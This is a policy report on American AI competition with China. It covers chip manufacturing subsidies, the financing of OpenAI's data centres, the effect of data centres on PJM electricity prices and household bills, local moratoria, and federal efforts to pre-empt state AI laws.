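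TSMC's Arizona output in 2026 is probably between 3% and 6% of the company's advanced production. TSMC originally planned for its first fab there to process 20,000 wafers (the silicon discs that are cut into chips) a month, or 240,000 a year. All its fabs together could process about 17 million in 2024, which gives this range if between a quarter and a half of those were for advanced chips. Including Intel would raise the American share of the world total and including Samsung's Korean factories would lower it, but either way the United States is still far from Raimondo's goal.

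In 2024, the trade association behind the 92% figure forecast that the United States would have 28% of advanced logic capacity by 2032, according to Converge Digest's *Semiconductor Industry Association Projects Rapid Expansion in U.S. Capacity*. That is possible, but Taiwan is expanding too. Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) describes a plant there that should start production in the first half of 2028, only months after TSMC's second Arizona fab.

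Once its silicon is made, an AI chip still needs advanced packaging, which joins the processor to fast memory. TSMC has done this mainly in Taiwan, and it began early construction of its first Arizona packaging plant only in 2026. If Taiwan were blockaded today, factories in Arizona could make the silicon for some AI chips but might have to send it abroad for packaging, possibly to Taiwan.

### The backstop dispute of November 2025

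AI companies need more than chip factories, and OpenAI has the largest plans of any of them. By November 2025 it had agreed to spend about $1.4 trillion on data centres and chips over eight years, while it expected to end the year with annual revenue of just over $20 billion. On 5 November its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that OpenAI hoped banks, investors and perhaps government would help finance this spending. She mentioned a federal "backstop", a guarantee that would make loans to the company safer and therefore cheaper.

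Friar withdrew the remark within hours, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had muddied her point. The next day David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote, "There will be no federal bailout for AI." He argued that the country had at least five major frontier model developers and that if one failed, others would take its place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres. He said it had discussed loan guarantees for US chip factories, which he considered a different matter.

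The company had nonetheless asked for other kinds of public help. In a letter to the White House on 27 October, it proposed extending the 35% chip tax credit to AI data centres, AI server makers and electricity grid equipment. It also recommended grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers to counter China. Unlike a backstop, a tax credit is paid whether or not the project succeeds, but in both cases the public shares the cost of a private investment.

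Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, pressed the White House to rule out a rescue. Later that month Sacks, arguing against restrictions on the industry, cited a newspaper estimate that AI investment accounted for half of economic growth and warned that "a reversal would risk recession". He was not asking for a bailout, but a government that believes a downturn in AI would cause a recession will find it hard to refuse one when a downturn comes.

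In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service described the tax credit as covering only chips and the machines that make them, so OpenAI had not yet got the wider credit it wanted. But public support has spread in other ways. In January 2026 the Commerce Department offered USA Rare Earth, a minerals company, $277 million in CHIPS Act funds and up to $1.3 billion in loans in return for shares. *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence* (Cytera, 2026) describes a shift in Washington from subsidising chip manufacturers to supporting everything that AI computing needs.

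### Too strategic to fail

A government can encourage risky lending without promising a rescue. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion for a year to build a data centre, with a 10% chance that it will fail and repay nothing. A lender that wants to earn 4% on average must charge 15.6% interest. If lenders think there is a 50% chance that the government would repay them after a failure, their risk of loss falls to 5% and they can charge 9.5%. The company saves about $610 million in interest, and taxpayers take on an expected loss of about $550 million that isn't recorded in any budget. Cheaper loans also encourage the company to build more, which would make its failure more damaging and a rescue more likely.

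The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, argues that competition with China has made American AI companies "too strategically important, to fail". Banks became too big to fail because their collapse would bring down other banks. An AI company could also hope for a rescue on the ground that its collapse would benefit China, even if little else in the economy depended on it.

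Military contracts give this argument some support. Chatham House, a London think tank, reports that the Pentagon launched a platform in December 2025 to provide its 3 million staff with AI models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If one of these companies closed, the armed forces would notice, but they could turn to the other three. Sacks's reply is convincing if a single developer fails, but much weaker if a general fall in AI investment hits all four at once.

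The Intel deal shows that the government will step in when a company it considers strategic is struggling. The terms may have discouraged other companies from seeking the same help, because Intel's existing shareholders gave up a tenth of the company for money it had already been awarded. But Intel's lenders gave up nothing, and the government became the company's largest shareholder. If AI companies expect similar treatment, their lenders have more reason to be careless than their shareholders do.

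### How much growth rests on AI investment

Estimates of AI's contribution to American economic growth in 2025 varied widely. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of the year. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attributed 39% of growth in the first three quarters to AI-related categories of investment. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, thought AI contributed close to nothing over the whole year.

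Imports explain much of the disagreement. Economic output counts only what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports from spending. If AI investment rises by $300 billion in a $30 trillion economy, it appears to add one percentage point to growth. If $200 billion of that pays for chips and servers from abroad, it adds only a third of a point. Furman did not subtract imports from his figure, which covers all computing investment, not just AI. He also cautioned that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have helped other industries grow.

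The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the damage from a collapse in AI spending. Rhodium Group forecast about $800 billion of spending on American AI infrastructure in 2026. If that fell by half, and half of the lost spending would have gone to imports, output would drop by $200 billion, or about 0.7%. That alone would be a mild shock, but falling share prices could also lead households to spend less, and loan losses could spread to banks. A government could respond with tax cuts or lower interest rates for everyone, which would protect the economy without rescuing AI companies or their lenders.

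### Insurance or subsidy

Defenders of the chip programme compare it to insurance. The premium is small beside the possible loss, and a country has to buy the cover before the disaster begins, because a fab takes years to build. Suppose the programme costs $80 billion, with $39 billion for grants and loans and about as much in tax credits. Bloomberg estimates that a blockade would cost the United States about $1 trillion in the first year and a war about $2 trillion. The table shows how likely each event would have to be, over the factories' working life, for the programme to pay for itself.

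| Share of the loss that American factories would prevent | Blockade | War |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 40% |
| 20% | 40% | 20% |
| 40% | 20% | 10% |

If the factories prevented only a tenth of the loss, the programme would be hard to justify as insurance alone. If they prevented two-fifths, it would be reasonable even if war were fairly unlikely. The share of the loss that factories could prevent therefore matters as much as the likelihood of a Chinese attack, which is the focus of most public argument. That share is probably still low, given the lack of packaging, and should rise as more plants open. The calculation also leaves out the factories' value in peacetime and the military importance of chips, both of which strengthen the case for the programme.

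Critics reply that the money went to rich companies that would have built in America anyway. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant two years before the Act, and it later added $200 billion to its plans with no announced increase in its grant. Its chairman, C.C. Wei, attributed the latest $100 billion to demand from American customers. The early announcements are weaker evidence than they look, because companies already expected subsidies. The Congressional Research Service cites research showing that chipmakers began hiring in anticipation of federal money as early as June 2021. Both of TSMC's later increases also followed threats of tariffs, and the second came after Congress raised the tax credit.

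Industry forecasts suggest the Act made a real difference. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) expected the United States to have 14% of the world's capacity for all chips by 2032, compared with 8% without new efforts to attract investment. The association represents companies that receive the grants, so it has an interest in showing that the grants work.

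The defenders' case is much weaker for AI data centres. Private investors were already spending vast sums on them, and a guarantee would mostly protect those investors from losses. It would add to the country's buffer only if it supported capacity that private investors would not otherwise fund and that could keep running without foreign supplies. A data centre full of Taiwanese chips would keep working for some years after a blockade began, but its owner could not replace the chips or add more.

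The tax credit expires at the end of 2026, which will partly test whether the factories needed it. If companies keep starting new fabs in 2027 and 2028, the critics will have a stronger case that demand alone was enough. A sharp drop in new fabs would suggest that the subsidy mattered, although part of the drop would be due to companies rushing to start projects before the deadline.

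## American data centres, electricity bills and local bans

AI companies need electricity as well as chips, and a new American data centre can wait years for a connection to the grid. Since January 2025 the federal government has tried to speed up the construction of data centres and power plants, often arguing that China will otherwise overtake the United States. Households pay part of the cost through their electricity bills, and dozens of local governments have responded by temporarily halting new data centres.

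### The case for building fast

On 21 January 2025, the day after taking office, President Trump announced Stargate at the White House. Under the plan, OpenAI, the software company Oracle, the Japanese investor SoftBank and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, would spend up to $500 billion on American data centres over four years. The money was private, but Trump promised to use emergency declarations to help the companies build and power the sites. He named China as a competitor, and OpenAI said the project would "secure American leadership in AI".

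Rivalry better explains how politicians presented Stargate than why the project began. Construction of the first site, in Abilene, Texas, had begun in 2024, and OpenAI needed the compute for its own business. DeepSeek released R1 the day before the announcement, too late to have influenced the plan.

The rivalry had more influence on federal policy, where presidents of both parties used it to justify changes to the rules:

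- On 14 January 2025 President Biden ordered the defence and energy departments to offer federal land for AI data centres. Developers had to cover the full cost, so that other customers' electricity prices would not rise.
- On 20 January Trump declared a national energy emergency, which allowed agencies to approve power plants and pipelines faster.
- From May the Energy Department ordered several old power plants to stay open past their closing dates, starting with the Campbell coal plant in Michigan. Its owner put the net cost at $80 million by the end of September, and customers across the region share the bill. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, linked such measures to winning the AI race.
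- On 23 July the White House published its AI Action Plan, entitled *Winning the Race*. On the same day Trump ordered faster permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts (MW) of power, and revoked Biden's order along with its rule about costs.

### Electricity growth in the two countries

The Action Plan said that American energy capacity had stagnated since the 1970s while China had "rapidly built out their grid". OpenAI made the same comparison in its October 2025 letter to the White House and warned of an "electron gap". By OpenAI's figures, China added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States added 51 GW.

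Capacity figures exaggerate the difference, because more than four-fifths of China's additions were solar and wind farms, which on average produce far less than their maximum. But the gap in actual output is also large. China's electricity generation rose from about 1,400 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2000 to about 10,000 in 2024, while America's rose only from about 3,800 to 4,300.

China's government also steers data centres towards its power supply. According to Beijing Review's *The Race to Power AI* (2026), an article in a Chinese state magazine, building and running a data centre in the western provinces costs 50% to 70% as much as in the east. The government wants those provinces to take on model training and other work that can tolerate a short delay. About 70% of the electricity that Chinese data centres use still comes from coal.

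Chinese AI developers have enough electricity but lack chips, so China's advantage in power generation doesn't mean that it is about to overtake the United States in AI. Beijing Review cites an estimate that the world's data centres used about 485 TWh in 2025, which is equal to about 5% of China's own generation. American companies can buy chips but struggle to connect them to the grid. That is a good reason for the United States to build power plants, but who should pay for them is a separate question.

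### How a data centre raises other people's bills

An electricity bill covers power plants, long-distance transmission lines and local wires. A new data centre can make each of these more expensive for other customers:

1. It may need new transmission lines, and grid operators spread much of their cost over a whole region. Lapp (2026), who heads the Maryland office that represents households in utility cases, said that Maryland customers were bearing $2 billion of a $22 billion set of projects. The state has few data centres to share that cost.
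2. It adds to demand at the busiest hours, so the grid operator has to pay more power plants to be available.
3. It runs day and night, so expensive power plants operate for more hours and set the market price more often.
4. It may never open. Grid operators buy years ahead on the basis of forecasts, and other customers pay if the demand does not appear.

The fourth risk is real but hard to measure. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a study for New Jersey's utility regulator, compared forecasts of demand from large new users in summer 2025 with actual demand. Demand was 14% above the forecast around Chicago and 12% below it in part of New Jersey. In three other zones, none of the expected demand appeared.

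A data centre can also lower other people's bills, because it helps pay for plants and lines that already exist. Suppose a grid costs $1,000 a year to run and sells 10 units of electricity at $100 each. A new data centre buys two more units. If it adds only $100 to the grid's costs, the price falls to about $92 a unit. If it adds $500 because the region has to build new plants, the price rises to $125. The effect depends on how much spare capacity the region has.

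### The PJM auctions

PJM Interconnection runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia, in an area stretching from New Jersey to Illinois. It holds capacity auctions, in which power plant owners offer to have their plants available when the grid needs them. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and generally pays every plant it selects the price of the most expensive offer it accepts.

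A small shortage can therefore be very expensive. Suppose a region needs 100 MW, and its plants offer exactly that for $30 per megawatt per day, or $3,000 a day in total. A data centre then needs one more megawatt, which costs $300 a day from the next available plant. This raises the price of all 101 MW to $300 per megawatt per day. The data centre pays $300 a day, while the combined bill for everyone else rises by $27,000 a day.

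The real auctions show the same pattern. Lahvis and colleagues cite calculations by Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, that large new loads, mostly data centres, raised the total cost of the auction for 2026/27 by 82.1% but the capacity bought by only 0.7%.

The prices in the table come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026), and each year runs from June to May. The last column gives Monitoring Analytics' estimates of the data centres' part of the cost, taken from the Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *Maryland electric bills are going up this fall*, Bloomberg's *Data Centers Added $6.5 Billion to Big US Grid's Power Cost* (2026) and Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). The 2026/27 figure is the three-auction total minus the figures for the other two auctions.

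| Year | Price per MW-day | Price without the cap (simulated) | Total cost | Part due to data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023/24 | $34.13 | No cap | $2.2 billion | No estimate |
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | No cap | $2.2 billion | No estimate |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | No cap | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $388.57 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $529.80 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion |
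| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $554.72 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion |

Prices would have risen further without a cap. When PJM simulated the 2028/29 auction without it, the total was $13.3 billion higher. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Data centers to add billions in power costs in 13 states* (2026) traces the cap to a settlement between PJM and Josh Shapiro, Pennsylvania's governor, who took legal action in December 2024. The cap also makes the last column misleading. Data centres seem to cost other customers less each year partly because the price cannot rise any further. The cap covers only one more auction, for 2029/30.

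High prices have so far attracted few of the new power plants they are meant to encourage. In its July 2026 auction, PJM bought 525 MW from new plants and upgrades, and fell 6,831 MW short of its reliability target (PJM, 2026). Most of the extra money therefore goes to the owners of existing plants.

Lahvis and colleagues give several reasons for the slow response. A data centre can open in two to three years, while new gas plants in the region have taken an average of 7.4 years just to get through the grid connection process. The three main makers of large gas turbines have long waiting lists but are reluctant to expand in case demand does not last. Investors have the same worry about power plants, since each auction guarantees a price for only one year.

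### What a household pays

The D.C. Office of the People's Counsel (2025) estimated that the auction for 2025/26 would add $10 a month, or 9%, to the average household bill in Washington. The capacity price there rose by about $220 per megawatt per day, or $6.70 per kilowatt per month, so the estimate implies that the average home needs about 1.5 kilowatts of capacity. If data centres caused the same share of the increase in Washington as in PJM as a whole, they account for about $7 of the $10.

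At the 2028/29 price, the same home would pay another $2.50 a month. Without the cap, it would pay about $10 more on top of that. These sums cover only capacity, not transmission lines or the energy itself.

Bills rose by similar or larger amounts elsewhere. WHYY's *Regional grid operator's 'auction' will result in higher electricity bills* reports a 10% rise in the Philadelphia area from June 2025. In New Jersey, average bills were 17% to 20% higher in 2025 than in 2024, though capacity was only one cause. The auction for 2026/27 had a smaller effect because the price was already high, and PJM (2025) expected it to raise some customers' bills by 1.5% to 5%.

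### Why studies disagree

Monitoring Analytics attributes $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the cost of the last four auctions to data centres. That is about $110 a year for each person in the region, although businesses pay part of it and utilities with their own power plants avoid some of it.

Some studies find little or no effect on prices. *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices* (Wiser and colleagues, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 2025) found that between 2019 and 2024, prices tended to rise less in American states where demand grew faster, as one would expect where the grid has spare capacity. But the data end before the jump in PJM's prices reached customers in June 2025, so the study cannot rule out a large effect since then.

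Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centres. In a 2024 study, JLARC, the state legislature's research body, concluded that the data centres were then paying the costs they caused, but that further growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's electricity bill by 2040, before inflation.

Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, accept that bills have risen but mainly blame PJM. They rebuilt PJM's model for deciding how much capacity it needs, and estimate that its errors cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells energy forecasts to industry clients, though that doesn't make the calculation wrong.

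PJM's mistakes and data centres can both be responsible for the same part of an increase in costs. In the 2025/26 auction, PJM left out two power plants near Baltimore that were still running, which raised costs by as much as $5 billion. Data centres added an estimated $9.3 billion. Together these come to as much as $14.3 billion, but costs rose by only $12.5 billion. The two effects overlap because the price rose sharply only when supply was tight, and removing either cause would have eased the shortage. Better rules at PJM would have reduced the effect of data centres on bills, but data centres still accounted for most of the new demand. PJM attributes to them about 30 of the 32 GW of growth it expects between 2024 and 2030.

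### Local bans and New York's halt

By July 2026, at least 54 local governments had passed a moratorium, or temporary ban, on data centres, and legislators in 12 states had proposed one. *Slowing data center construction signals the need for pro-growth reforms* (Dorsey and Wagoner, 2026), an opinion article that opposes the bans, reports these counts and cites a March poll in which 65% of Americans opposed a data centre in their own community. Opponents object to electricity prices, noise, water use and the loss of land. They include rural residents of Republican states and some Republican politicians, according to *The unlikely coalition behind the campaign against data centers* (Rosen, 2026).

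On 14 July, New York became the first state to impose a statewide halt on large data centres. The legislature had already passed a one-year moratorium, but Governor Kathy Hochul acted by executive order instead (Hughes, *Gov. Kathy Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers*, 2026). Her order stops state environmental permits for data centres of 50 MW or more while officials write common standards for them (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order*, 2026).

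MeriTalk reports that the moratorium does not apply to companies whose permit applications were already complete, or to local permits. Data centres used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research are also exempt. The order can last until July 2027, but officials could lift it earlier.

### The Ratepayer Protection Act

Congress considered a bill to make data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need. A House committee approved it unanimously in July 2026, although the data-centre industry opposed late changes (Davidson, *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act*, 2026). The House passed it 417 to 3 in September. The Center for Data Innovation supported the principle but wanted it to cover factories and other large users too (*Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users*, 2026).

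The bill then failed in the Senate. On 17 September, a Democrat blocked the first attempt to pass it (Weaver, 2026, *Senate Democrat blocks data center electricity costs bill*). On 30 September, the vote to advance it was 57 to 43, three short of the 60 votes it needed. Only four Democrats supported it (Boudreaux, 2026, *U.S. Senate tanks bill meant to shield Americans*). The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless the Senate takes it up again.

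The two parties disagreed about what the bill would do. Jones (2026), in *Ratepayer Protection Act Rejection Raises Cost Questions*, describes the Senate version as a federal standard under which large users would pay the full extra cost of power plants, transmission lines and local wires. But the bill would have amended a 1978 law that only requires state regulators to consider such standards. Regulators would have had a year to "commence consideration" and could then have rejected the standard. Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, agreed that data centres should pay for their upgrades, but said the bill did nothing to require it. Republicans replied that Democrats had voted against relief for working families.

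Durbin was right about the text, so the bill's defeat probably changed little. States were already adopting special rates for very large customers, and the consultancy ClearView Energy Partners expected the bill to "largely reinforce" that trend (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*).

Even a binding version would have left much of the problem in PJM's territory unsolved. Maryland's regulator can decide how utilities divide costs among Maryland customers, but it cannot stop Virginia's data centres from raising the capacity price in all 13 states. Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, wants data centres to bring their own power plants or buy capacity in a separate auction. Google, Meta, Microsoft and others promised at the White House in March 2026 to protect consumers from higher prices, but Bowring told Utility Dive that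 they cannot keep this promise under PJM's current rules.

PJM has proposed a special auction to cover the shortage. The plan would protect households only if states acted to keep the costs off their bills (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

### Claims that China is behind the opposition

Some Republicans argue that China is encouraging the opposition to slow America down. In autumn 2026 The Hayride, a Louisiana political site, reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson had called the opposition a "Chinese psyop" (psychological operation). Trump has called the national backlash a "conspiracy".

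Dorsey and Wagoner's evidence is that Chinese and Russian state media, including China Daily, the Global Times and RT, have criticised American data centres. This shows that Beijing's media see an advantage in the dispute, but not that China paid for or organised any local campaign, or that the coverage changed many minds. Dorsey and Wagoner accept that not every opponent is being manipulated.

Showing that China caused the opposition would require evidence such as payments to campaign groups, or networks of fake accounts with a large audience among local residents. Without such evidence, the simpler explanation is that people object to higher bills and to large industrial buildings nearby. The House vote fits that explanation, since nearly every member of both parties supported a bill meant to stop data centres from shifting their costs to other customers.

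The accusation is another harm caused by the rivalry. Politicians who treat complaints about bills as foreign propaganda have less reason to deal with the bills. Officials who make the charge without proof would also make a real influence campaign harder to expose.

### Whether the backlash threatens the lead

Supporters of fast construction fear that local opposition will give China an advantage. The Atlantic Council's *Backlash against data centers could cost the US its AI edge* (2026) urges policymakers and technology companies to win public support for the infrastructure AI needs. Dorsey and Wagoner point to a Bloomberg report that companies had cancelled or delayed half of planned data centres at the start of 2026, and blame this partly on local bans. But the report was about American reliance on imported Chinese electrical equipment, which would not arrive sooner if New York allowed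 more construction.

Local bans also stop less construction than they seem to, because companies can build elsewhere. Dorsey and Wagoner expect companies to move to places such as Texas and Florida. This limits the national effect as long as enough states still welcome data centres. On SemiAnalysis's estimates of 56 GW in the United States and 24 GW in China, the United States would still have more than twice China's capacity if bans prevented 5 GW. The effect on frontier models could be larger if bans stopped a few of the biggest sites, where developers train those models.

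Making data centres pay their own costs is a much smaller obstacle than a ban, because increases that are painful for a household are small next to the cost of an AI data centre. Industry estimates for a 1 GW AI data centre, including its chips, range from about $35 billion to $60 billion. By early 2026 a new gas plant cost around $3,000 per kilowatt, or $3 billion for 1 GW, so paying for the whole plant would add 5% to 9% to the cost of the data centre. Without the cap, a 1 GW data centre would pay about $200 million a year in capacity charges at the 2028/29 price, which is less than 3% of the lowest estimate, spread over five years.

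In 2025 the utility AEP Ohio began to require new data centres to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserved, even if they used less. Requests for connections fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. Many of the lost requests were probably speculative, because developers often apply in several places for a single project. Some may have been real projects that moved to states with easier terms. The remaining 13 GW is still very large demand for one utility.

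A rule that makes data centres bring their own power before they open could slow them far more, because of the long wait for gas turbines. PJM is working on a compromise that would let data centres connect sooner if they agree to cut their use when supplies are tight. They would lose some computing time, but much less than if they waited years for a new plant.

If the aim is to stay ahead of China, charging data centres for their own costs is probably worth the small delay. It would remove one of the main reasons for local bans and show the companies that decide how much to build what the build-out costs. Some towns would still refuse data centres because residents object to the noise or water use.

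## Efforts to block state AI laws in the name of competition with China

Since 2025 the Trump administration, many Republicans in Congress and much of the technology industry have tried to stop states from regulating AI. They want pre-emption, a federal rule that overrides state laws or prevents states from making them. This would remove legal protections from American households, which have already helped pay for new data centres through their electricity bills. Supporters argue that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies and help China catch up. Congress had passed no pre-emption rule by December 2026. The state safety laws in dispute probably shortened the United States' lead over China by only days.

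### The ten-year ban and the executive order

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, without replacing their laws with a federal one. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article that opposes this approach, reports that supporters of the ban warned of losing the AI arms race to China. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said that month that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

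The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The ban had little public support. In a May 2025 survey cited in Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026), more than 70% of likely voters wanted both state and federal regulators to have a role in AI policy.

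Republican leaders tried again in November. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted to add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill, according to StateScoop, a news site about state government. President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", as Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. But two Republican governors, Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, opposed the idea, according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*. Congress did not adopt the ban.

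On 11 December Trump issued an executive order instead. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court, and it barred states with "onerous" laws from some federal broadband funds. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes these terms and the objections of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group. The White House also directly pressured Republican allies in Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026*.

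The campaign had mixed results. In 2024, Colorado passed a law to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help make decisions about people, such as hiring decisions. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one that mainly requires companies to give notice. The lawsuits may have contributed, but the legislature had already amended the law once. In Connecticut, Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law in 2026 even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, asked for a veto.

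### The federal bills of 2026

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and wanted it enacted by the end of the year, a deadline that Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* calls ambitious. Technology companies and venture capitalists praised the plan. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) reported that lawmakers in states with existing AI laws criticised it.

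In June two members of the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a compromise draft that would have blocked some state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). In return, developers of frontier models would have had to disclose risks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). More than 200 state legislators, almost evenly split between the parties, asked Congress to remove the pre-emption clause, warning that it would hamper them while AI was advancing quickly (Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026)).

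In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and set rules for their own purchases.

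On 19 November, after Democrats had won control of the next House, Trahan announced a further change that would make the federal law a minimum and let states keep any law that protected people more strongly. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of the month. In eighteen months, the main proposal in Congress had gone from a ten-year ban on state regulation to a national minimum that states could exceed.

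Federal agencies have also tried to pre-empt state laws without Congress. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that existing federal rules override state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to do this. If a court agreed with the commission, companies could gain much of the protection from state laws that Congress had refused them.

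### Who made the argument, and why

Technology companies were using China as a reason to avoid regulation well before the current dispute. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation by the AI news site Transformer, cites Mark Zuckerberg's Senate testimony in 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data. He warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America "fall behind Chinese competitors".

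By 2024 opponents of state AI laws were making the same case. California was considering SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before release. A website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the AI race with China. Its chief executive said that a "patchwork of uncoordinated state laws" would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead".

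Some of the same investors and executives have put money into elections. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched Leading the Future, a campaign fund that raised over $100 million. Its stated aims include opposing policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

Companies also made this argument directly to the government when the White House asked for advice on AI policy in February 2025. OpenAI's reply in March mentioned China more than 30 times. According to Transformer, it cited China in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Google asked for federal pre-emption of state laws on frontier models, partly to protect national security. Both companies develop such models, so they would have lower costs and less legal risk if those state laws did not apply.

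That interest does not make the argument false or prove that its proponents don't believe it. One test of their sincerity is whether they still want to hold China back when it would cost American companies money. Amodei partly passes. He wants to restrict chip sales, though this also hurts Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and Anthropic has supported state laws that bind Anthropic itself. Meta does less well, because it pays for warnings about China while belonging to a trade group that opposes tighter chip controls.

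David Sacks, the White House adviser who opposed safety rules on the grounds that they would handicap the US against China, also worked to loosen export controls on chips. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, doubts that a sober view of the race could lead to both positions. But they are consistent with Sacks's definition of victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", which both exports and light regulation could help bring about. That definition is weak because a country can sell chips to most of the world and still help its main rival build better models.

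Transformer has interests of its own. It discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has also supported think tanks that helped shape the Biden administration's chip restrictions. But most of its evidence about companies comes from public advertisements, testimony and submissions, which anyone can check.

### How much lead a safety rule costs

Alexander estimated what the main safety laws would cost a developer. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act broadly require the largest companies to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic risks and report dangerous results. Two non-profit groups that run similar tests have budgets of about $5 million and $15 million a year, so Alexander assumed a large company would spend $25 million on testing. He expected a model like GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion to train, so testing would add about 0.1% to the training cost.

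People at AI companies told Alexander that staff time, complexity and delay would raise the figure to about 1%. He added another 1% for stricter laws that might follow, such as compulsory outside audits. An American developer that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could then train one about 9.8 times as large.

Alexander also estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years. If each doubling of the advantage is worth the same time, reducing it from tenfold to A-fold loses log₁₀(10/A) times one to two years. The table applies this formula to his estimates and to a higher one. The last row uses a think tank's estimate, cited by Alexander, of what would happen if the United States allowed large sales of leading chips to China.

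| Policy | Compute advantage left | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules add 1% to training costs | 9.9 to 1 | 2 to 3 days |
| Safety rules add 2% | 9.8 to 1 | 3 to 6 days |
| Safety rules add 10% | 9.1 to 1 | 15 to 30 days |
| Large sales of leading chips to China | 2 to 1 | 8 to 17 months |

The $25 billion training cost looks high for OpenAI, whose annualized sales were just over $20 billion at the end of 2025. But the conclusion does not depend on that figure. If training cost only $1 billion, $25 million of tests would add 2.5% to the cost, and the lead would shrink by about four to eight days.

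Delay could matter more than money. A law that made developers wait 30 days before releasing each model would take a month off the lead in released models, although developers could use the time to train the next one. Mitchell reports in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* that Trump himself signed an order in 2026 asking some companies for a similar wait, to give the government 30 days to review frontier models before release. The lead may be only a few months long, so supporters of pre-emption would have a stronger case against state laws that imposed a month's delay.

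Some safety rules could also protect the US lead. California requires large developers to describe how they keep unreleased models from being stolen. If this requirement prompts a company to improve its security and that prevents one theft by a Chinese spy, the rule could save far more time than the paperwork takes.

Alexander accepts that laws on the use of AI may be more harmful. Colorado's original law would have required schools, hospitals and businesses to review their systems every year for discrimination and to let people appeal decisions. Small organisations might have avoided AI altogether. If Jeffrey Ding is right that wide adoption matters more than having the best model, laws of this kind could hurt the United States most. The FRONTIER Act would leave them to the states.

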